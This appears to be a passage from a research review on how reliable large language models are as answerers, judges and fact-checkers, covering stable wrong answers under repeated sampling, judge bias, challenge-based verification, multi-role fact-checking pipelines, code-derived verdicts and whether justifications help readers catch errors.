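Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 hardly reduces stable errors, so Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors are a structural problem. A simpler explanation is that, with four multiple-choice answers, their scoring formula can only produce 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore selects the same cases, those in which all four answers agreed.

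The paper also reports that 77.7% of the stable errors (942 of 1,213) were the same wrong answer in every version. The three multiple-choice sets also had 942 stable errors, so the percentage probably reflects the share of errors that came from multiple-choice questions, where a stable answer is identical by definition.

The 23,170 observations also come from 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times on average. A question that a model always gets wrong can add many stable errors to the total, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if each observation came from a different question.

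### When models share the same errors

Asking a second model might expose a stable error, but only if the two models make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 282 shared errors on the 4,264 items that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had in common, compared with about 45 expected if the models erred independently. In 159 of the 282, both models' wrong answers were stable.

Two models may err on the same questions because they learned the same falsehoods, or because some questions are harder than others for any model. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

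The paper's conclusion that comparing models does not detect these errors is too strong. At the overall rates, each model would have made roughly 220 stable errors on the common items. If 159 of these were shared, the other model gave a right or unstable answer in about three cases out of ten, and a user who compared the two could have caught at least some of those errors.

### A larger audit on harder questions

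A stable answer can be far less reliable on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students collected 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

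The Spearman correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was positive for every combination of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1, or as close to 1 as ties allow, if correct answers always had more agreement than wrong ones. The table shows how agreement related to correctness on GPQA, counting at least 80% agreement as high.

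| Model | Results with high agreement | Wrong, all results | Wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest self-agreement, but keeping only its high-agreement answers lowered the error rate by just 4 percentage points. Its average agreement was 89%, while its majority answers were right 48% of the time, which explains its expected calibration error of 0.41. GPT-4.1 mini had lower self-agreement but was slightly more accurate.

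The same level of agreement therefore doesn't imply the same probability of being correct on every task. In the financial study, 5.8% of stable answers were wrong, compared with 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA. The studies define stability differently, but most of the gap comes from difficulty, since the overall error rates were 8.7% and 52%. A user has to know how often a judge is wrong on similar material before converting agreement into a probability.

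Some of GPT-4.1's agreement also depended on the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across the orderings only 56% of the time. Repeating a question with the options in a fixed order would not have revealed this.

These models are now old, and the students did not record which versions they used. In May 2026, Ding repeated part of the comparison with versions dated April 2025, on 48 questions with 20 answers each. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's, with 89% agreement compared with 82%, but both models were right on 48% of the questions.

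Ding then tried three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest average agreement, at 94%, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. These results resemble the GPT-4.1 result, but the check covered only 48 GPQA questions with 10 answers each, and Ding could not control the temperature. Opus had high agreement on about 42 questions and got about 15 of them wrong. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models.

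The Claude and GPT models also shared some errors. On 14 questions that Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, but their general preferences among the options would predict about 5. All four models missed 6 of the 46 questions they had in common. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer, so a few of these shared errors may not be errors.

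### Why wrong answers agree

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) studies self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. According to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026), Tan's team did not find fewer of these errors in larger models, and all four kinds of detection method the team tested struggled to find them.

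The 2026 paper examines how much of this agreement could come from a fixed preference for one wrong answer. If a model chooses B on 80% of runs and the correct answer, C, on 20%, fifty independent runs will nearly always produce a majority for B, with about 40 votes. The runs don't need to depend on one another to agree, because the model has the same preference for B on every run.

The team tested this explanation on Ding's data. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from some groups of 50 answers and simulated independent choices with those preferences. They then compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in other groups whose majority answer was wrong. The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the actual agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five openly available models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulations reproduced essentially all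 of it on both sets.

The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may have come from how the answers were collected. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, while the open models all received prompts under one fixed procedure. The analysis also does not explain why a model prefers a wrong answer. The cause could be its training or a flawed question.

Still, the result fits how averaging works. More runs give a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, and on these questions that answer is wrong. Ding's data suggest that fewer runs can be enough. In a simulation that stopped asking once the answers had clearly settled, the average number of runs fell from 50 to about 20, and the error rate did not increase.

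### Stable judges that disagree with people

Those studies tested models that answered questions, while *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested models as judges of another model's answers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote 300 responses to questions in subjects such as mathematics and writing. Nine people scored the responses from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored each response three times.

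| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more stable judge but agreed less with people. Scoring each response more times would hardly have helped, because its three scores for a response typically differed by less than a point, while its average score was 23 points too high.

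LLaMA-3-8B also ranked the responses differently from people, so subtracting 23 points from each of its scores would correct the average but leave its correlation with the human scores at 0.275. The correlation was 0.592 for factual questions and only 0.026 for mathematics, although the model's scores were highly repeatable overall.

The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so human disagreement does not explain the gap. However, both judges are small, old models, and they graded the general quality of very weak answers. The study shows that a judge can be almost perfectly stable and still judge poorly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with current judges.

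### Whether surviving a challenge is a better sign

A model could also test an answer by defending it. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 GPQA questions and broke its reasoning for each into checkable steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 could accept the reasoning, reject it or challenge a step. An answer passed if Haiku accepted the reasoning and Sonnet had not changed its answer.

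The table compares this method with two based on agreement between answers. In the last row, Sonnet reviewed its own work, and an answer passed if it stayed the same after the review and when the researchers asked again.

| Sign of reliability | Answers that passed | Right, among those that passed | Right, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku accepted the answer | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Haiku accepted it after at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
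| Eight separate answers all agreed | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| The answer stayed the same on review | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% |

Sedoc and colleagues conclude that a defensible argument, rather than agreement between samples, identifies reliable answers. Their results support this only against the last method, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and even that comparison is weak because only 14 answers failed the review. Agreement among eight answers was more precise than either version of the challenge, and it passed more answers than the stricter version did.

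The challenge used fewer model calls, about three per question in the basic version and six in the stricter one, compared with eight for the separate answers. It also caught mistakes that agreement among the separate answers missed. Of the 142 questions on which all eight answers agreed, Sonnet's majority answer was wrong on 12. Eight of these 12 wrong answers did not pass the stricter challenge, and neither did 27 of the 130 right ones. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 96.3% were right. This is promising for finding stable errors, but 12 errors are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

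The usefulness of a challenge also depends on the challenger's knowledge. When Sonnet and Haiku attempted the harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 15.2% of the answers that passed the challenge were right, compared with about 22% of the rest. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenging, the figures were 59.0% and 31.0%.

The results do not contradict *Jagged Judges*, in which objections mostly moved verdicts away from the reference labels. The challenge method treats a changed answer as a warning, and this can be useful even if the new answer is no better.

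### When stability closely tracks accuracy

The case for trusting a stable verdict is strongest on subjects that a model learned well in training. In one informal experiment, four models estimated how many hours of play each of eight sports leagues had in a season. Each model answered five times in each of two rounds, with web search on. Across the 64 resulting averages, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with stability (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit).

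The experimenter then removed cases where a model had declined to answer a simpler question about the league from memory. This left 52 averages and raised R² to 0.995. A trend fitted to the first half of the data predicted accuracy in the second half to within 3.6 percentage points.

However, eight leagues and one kind of question are a small sample. The way the experiment measured accuracy also helps explain the close fit between stability and accuracy. The experiment scored each answer by its closeness to the truth and averaged the scores. If the true total is 100 hours and the five answers are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 70, the average accuracy is 94%. The same outlier lowers the stability score, so the two measures fall together. But five answers of 70 would be perfectly stable and only 70% accurate.

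The experiment found answers that were consistently too high, mostly for obscure leagues, and the filter removed some of them. Its result is therefore plausible when a model knows the subject and makes occasional mistakes, which repetition exposes. It is much less reassuring when the model applies the same mistaken assumption every time.

### What carries over to verdicts on support

None of these studies compares the stability of "supported" verdicts with their accuracy. Abbasli and colleagues define confidence as the probability that evidence supports a claim, but they test whether answers are factually correct. Dixon's small experiment, described in the previous section, came closer by comparing the probabilities models gave with the correct ones for the evidence supplied, but its cases were artificial.

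With any judge, averaging cannot remove bias, and a large group of stable verdicts can contain most of the errors even if its error rate is low. The percentages do not generalize, because they depend on the model, the difficulty of the questions and the possible answers.

Agreement may be less informative for support verdicts than for open questions. A judge choosing between two labels will often repeat a verdict by chance, whereas two guesses at a number between 0 and 999 will rarely match. In Ding's audit, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the number of possible answers may not fully explain this result.

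The closest evidence on reading supplied material comes from FinQA, which requires a model to use tables in the prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made 327 errors, of which 271 (83%) were stable, compared with 48% of errors on the easier of the two exam levels. FinQA asks for a number rather than a verdict on a claim, but relying on supplied evidence did not prevent stable errors.

Stored knowledge can help a model answer quiz questions consistently and correctly, but it can also make the model consistently wrong about whether evidence supports a claim, as with the judge whose stored knowledge identified the headache tablet as ibuprofen. Such a judge's stable verdicts would be most misleading when a claim is true but the evidence doesn't support it.

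Researchers could measure this directly by having people label claims of all four kinds in the headache table and running a judge on each claim several times. They could then calculate the error rate among the judge's stable verdicts separately for each kind, because it could be much higher for claims that are true but unsupported than for all the claims together. If 12 of 200 stable verdicts were wrong, the true error rate for similar claims would probably be between about 3.5% and 10%.

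## Comparisons of checking procedures

A developer who wants better verdicts can ask the same judge several times, replace it with a larger model, or divide the work among several models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using the same evidence for each.

### More roles or a larger model

The team used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators had recorded the evidence on each claim as questions and answers. The team mixed these with items written for other claims on similar topics, and gave every procedure the same packet for each claim, usually of eight passages. No procedure could search for more evidence, so the results depend only on how well each one used the packet.

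In the "Tribunal", the procedure with several roles, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim and quote passages to support them. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing which side they were meant to support. A program then computes the verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if none do. The team also tried a combination that uses the Tribunal's verdict when there is one and a single judge's verdict otherwise.

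In the table, a verdict of "not enough information" counts as an abstention and any other verdict counts as a decision. The numbers of right and wrong decisions are calculated from the published results.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
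| Qwen 3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 121 | 38 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 121 | 32 | 16,709 | 299 |
| 9B judge, overridden by 9B Tribunal | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |

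Voting and overriding each improved the 9B judge by about 3 percentage points but used at least five times as many tokens. The gain was likely between 0.3 and 6.7 points for voting and between 0 and 6 points for overriding.

The larger judges scored lower mainly because they answered "not enough information" more often. For example, one claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail terms but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information". The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge arguably followed it more closely.

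The 9B judge made 35 more right decisions than the 27B judge, but also 22 more wrong ones. The 27B judge is therefore the better choice if a wrong decision does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The result does not show that larger models judge evidence worse in general, because the team developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off reasoning in all the models.

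The Tribunal's outcome depended most on its auditor, so the Tribunal was much like a second judge. Two Tribunals with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, compared with only 72% to 75% for two with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes.

Choosing an auditor from another company did not make its errors more independent. The Gemma judge and the 27B Qwen judge scored 0.78 for error overlap, compared with 0.52 for the two Qwen judges. On this scale, 0 means that two judges' errors overlap only as much as their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they fall on the same claims. Every version of the Tribunal also overturned some of the single judge's correct verdicts, about four or five in every hundred.

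### How the Tribunal admits a finding

The program accepts a quotation only if it appears in the cited passage as one unbroken stretch. It ignores differences in spacing, quotation mark style and dash style, but rejects a quotation that joins separate sentences, has fewer than two words or has fewer than eight characters. It does not process an assertion further without a valid quotation.

The auditor then decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither. The program admits the finding only if the auditor agrees with the proposer and confirms that the quotations cover the whole claim, in context and for the right subject and period. A refutation must also identify the wrong words in the claim and quote the fact that contradicts them. If some admitted findings support the claim and others refute it, the verdict is "conflicting evidence".

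The 9B Tribunal admitted 208 of the 388 findings that its models proposed. The auditor classified 129 of the others as proving nothing and 27 as proving the opposite. It approved the remaining 24, but another rule blocked them.

A rule that requires numerical comparisons to cover a period stated in the claim can block a sound finding. One claim said that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all classified the claim as refuted, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the 27B version, the auditor also found that the figures refuted the claim, but the program rejected this finding because the claim stated no period.

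### Where the errors arise

Tests with fixed evidence measure how well a procedure interprets evidence it is given, but an ordinary fact-checker also has to find evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues followed the annotators' evidence through each stage of a system built on the 9B model in their companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They checked 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a later set of claims written to be difficult for automated systems.

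The system first searched small collections that held little besides the annotators' evidence, then the whole of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. The table shows where the system lost the annotators' evidence when it searched once and gave a wrong answer. It leaves out Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", which have no such evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
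|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the system left it out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| The judge received it and gave the wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| The task failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all of the errors occurred after the search. With the full collections, most occurred when some evidence was missing, although other passages might still have been enough to settle some of those claims. The 20 errors in the last column are also less certain, because for AVeriTeC the team could only check that the search had returned a passage from each cited page, which may not have been the relevant passage.

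More elaborate searching helped little. On the full collections, a search agent that chose its own queries returned the complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search did, and it used 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, its accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simpler procedure, which asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient before searching again, gained 1 to 4 points in one run but used more than twice as many calls.

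The most important result for overclaims concerns the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". With the small collections, the system correctly classified 38 of the 39 claims that had no passage on their subject, but only 11 of the 26 that had passages about a closely related claim. With the whole of Wikipedia available, it correctly classified only 14 of the 65, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The judge therefore seems much better at recognising evidence about the wrong subject than relevant evidence that does not settle the claim. Nobody checked whether some of the new verdicts had good evidence that the annotators had missed.

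### One claim and four rules

Before the system returns a verdict, a program applies four validation rules to the judge's reply. In the earlier Labor Day example, the model concluded that the claim was refuted but entered "supported". That verdict fails the stance alignment rule because the model had not marked any passage as supporting the claim. The table shows what would have happened if the model had entered "refuted".

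| Rule | Requirement | Labor Day claim, with "refuted" entered |
|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | The model must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more. | Passes if the model was confident enough, because it had marked the passage as refuting the claim. |
| Coverage | For "supported", the model must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. | Does not apply to "refuted". |
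| Conflict declaration | The verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if passages point both ways, and only then. | Passes, because no passage supported the claim. |
| Attribution review | If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks who said what, and when. | Does not apply, because the claim has no such word. |

When a model's reply contradicts itself, the program could derive the verdict from the model's assessments of the passages instead of defaulting to "not enough information". This would have given the right label in all five such cases, and in 19 of 27 such cases in a test of ten judges on identical packets.

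With the small collections, the rules changed 24 verdicts, of which ten went from correct to wrong, five went from wrong to correct, and nine remained wrong. Attribution review caused most of the new errors by withholding ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. In one case, the program misread "states" as a reporting verb in the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states". The conflict rule changed five verdicts, of which three were corrected and two remained wrong.

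Pavlíček and colleagues had used these claims while developing the system, so the error rates may differ on new material.

### Letting code set the verdict

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks what people say about the law or medical guidance in spoken conversations, such as a traffic stop or a medical visit. The system does not let the AI model fill in the verdict field. It runs on a desktop computer, so the recording never leaves the device.

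For each claim, a search retrieves up to five official rules. A 7-billion-parameter model restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of the retrieved rules or "none", and quotes the rule's deciding words. It then labels the claim and the rule as the same, different or unrelated. A program turns these answers into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The model can cite only retrieved rules, and if it cites none, the verdict is always "not covered".

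On 141 claims about traffic law, the system was 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.7% for an earlier prompt that asked the model directly for the verdict. Readers can calculate the counts below from the published figures.

| Result | Model gives the verdict | Code derives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right "supported" or "contradicted" verdicts | 95 | 97 |
| Supported claims called contradicted | 10 | 1 |
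| Contradicted claims called supported | 3 | 4 |
| "Not covered" verdicts | 33 | 39 |

Forcha and colleagues call the errors in the middle two rows serious, and the new procedure reduced them from 13 to 5. The whole improvement came from rejecting fewer sound claims, many of which the model had misjudged because they contained words such as "can't" or "only". The procedure accepted one more contradicted claim than before, so these results don't show that it is better at stopping false claims. It also gave a definite verdict on six fewer claims and caught 39 of the 59 contradicted claims, down from 45.

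The paper attributes the reduction to one change "alone", deriving the verdict in code, but the new prompt also made the model restate the claim and quote the rule first. Either step might have helped the model with negatives. A fairer test would keep both steps and change only whether the model or the code gives the verdict.

Retrieval made a larger difference. Without the retrieved rules, the same model made 20 serious errors on the traffic claims and 20 on a set of 148 allergy claims, compared with 5 on each for the full system. Most of its errors on the allergy claims were rejections of true statements of recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. One would expect such errors from a model relying on outdated stored knowledge.

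The test claims are a weak guide to real conversations. The system's developers wrote them, so they may omit cases the developers overlooked. They are also cleaner than real speech. In live sessions, for example, the speech recogniser produced "drink white driving". The rules left only 16 of the 141 claims unsettled, and both prompts got all 16 right, so the test provides little evidence about claims that go slightly further than a rule allows. With so few claims, the true reduction in serious errors could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per 141 claims.

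### What software can settle

Some developers argue that a model should never answer a question that ordinary software can settle. A program can check whether a cited paper exists, whether its details match the citation, whether it has been retracted and whether a quotation appears in it. The program gives the same answer every time, and when it fails, an engineer can find the rule responsible. The model then has to decide only whether the passage supports the claim. If the system cannot complete a check, it reports the claim as unverified.

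Passing such checks does not make a citation reliable. In one informal simulation, a program scored about 48 genuine citations and 52 invented ones, and rejected any that scored too low. It rejected none of the genuine citations but only 19 of the invented ones (a recall of 37%), so 33 of the 81 citations that passed (41%) were invented.

However, the simulation did not test the most promising checks, which are looking up the sources and comparing quotations. Its program instead judged citations by their age, web domain and suspicious wording. Looking up the sources would probably have caught many of the invented ones, but it would not have caught a genuine source that fails to support the claim, which is the usual problem with an overclaim.

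An exact quotation has the same limit. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the Tribunal after removing the annotators' evidence, which left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A leftover passage about an unrelated news story attributed a statement to "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as evidence against the claim, and the 9B auditor accepted that it exposed the claim's source. Because the quotation was genuine, the program issued a verdict of "refuted".

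The 9B Tribunal reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims in this test, and the 9B judge on 43. Most of these verdicts matched the reference labels, so some of the leftover passages may have been relevant, or the models may have used information from their training. With a 27B auditor, the number of verdicts fell to 25, and that auditor rejected the vegan quotation.

Quotation checks are still worth making, since the stable judge in *TenetBench* sometimes quoted words that were not in the text. Comparing numbers can also help. CLAIMGATE accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15, and a simple program could have caught the mismatch. But the Kenya and "goes to states" examples show that a fixed rule can fail when the check requires understanding the sentence, so software is safest for questions with exact answers.

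### Whether a justification helps the reader

People often use a model's written justification to decide whether to trust its answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. They used answers to mathematical and factual questions, not judgments about whether evidence supports a claim.

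Their measure, *v*<sub>bal</sub>, starts with raters who see only the question and the answer and say whether the answer is right. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the raters judged it correctly. The raters then judge the answers with the justification:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = average, over the four groups, of the share judged correctly with the justification

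As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5. A justification that always led to the correct judgement would score 1.

In a small human study, 19 students each judged eight mathematical answers without a justification and eight with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements in 152, so the justifications did not noticeably help, but the study does not show that they did harm.

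The other results come from three small language models acting as raters. Their agreement with the students, measured by kappa, was about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but raters with that level of agreement can still disagree often.

Training that made models much more accurate did little to improve verifiability. After one model was trained on people's preferences between answers, raters who saw its justifications caught 60% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, down from 72%. More accurate models also tended to score lower on verifiability, perhaps because their justifications are more persuasive or because their remaining errors are harder for a small rater to spot.

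The team then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. *v*<sub>bal</sub> was between 0.63 and 0.78 before the rewriting, and the table shows the range of changes.

| Change to the justification | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer, simpler or more formal style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
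| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing the style had no consistent benefit. Making only the least confident answers sound less certain usually gained less than 0.02, about as much as making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Reflect-and-rephrase compares an answer with other attempts at the same question and points out where they disagree. It helped every model in mathematics, where a disagreement often exposes a faulty step. It was less useful for factual questions, and it cannot expose an error that all the attempts share.

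Oracle-rephrase has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each factual statement and mark the ones that are wrong or that it cannot verify. This procedure improved *v*<sub>bal</sub> for every model on factual questions. But the raters read Claude's corrections along with the original justification, so part of the gain may come from their trusting a better-informed model.
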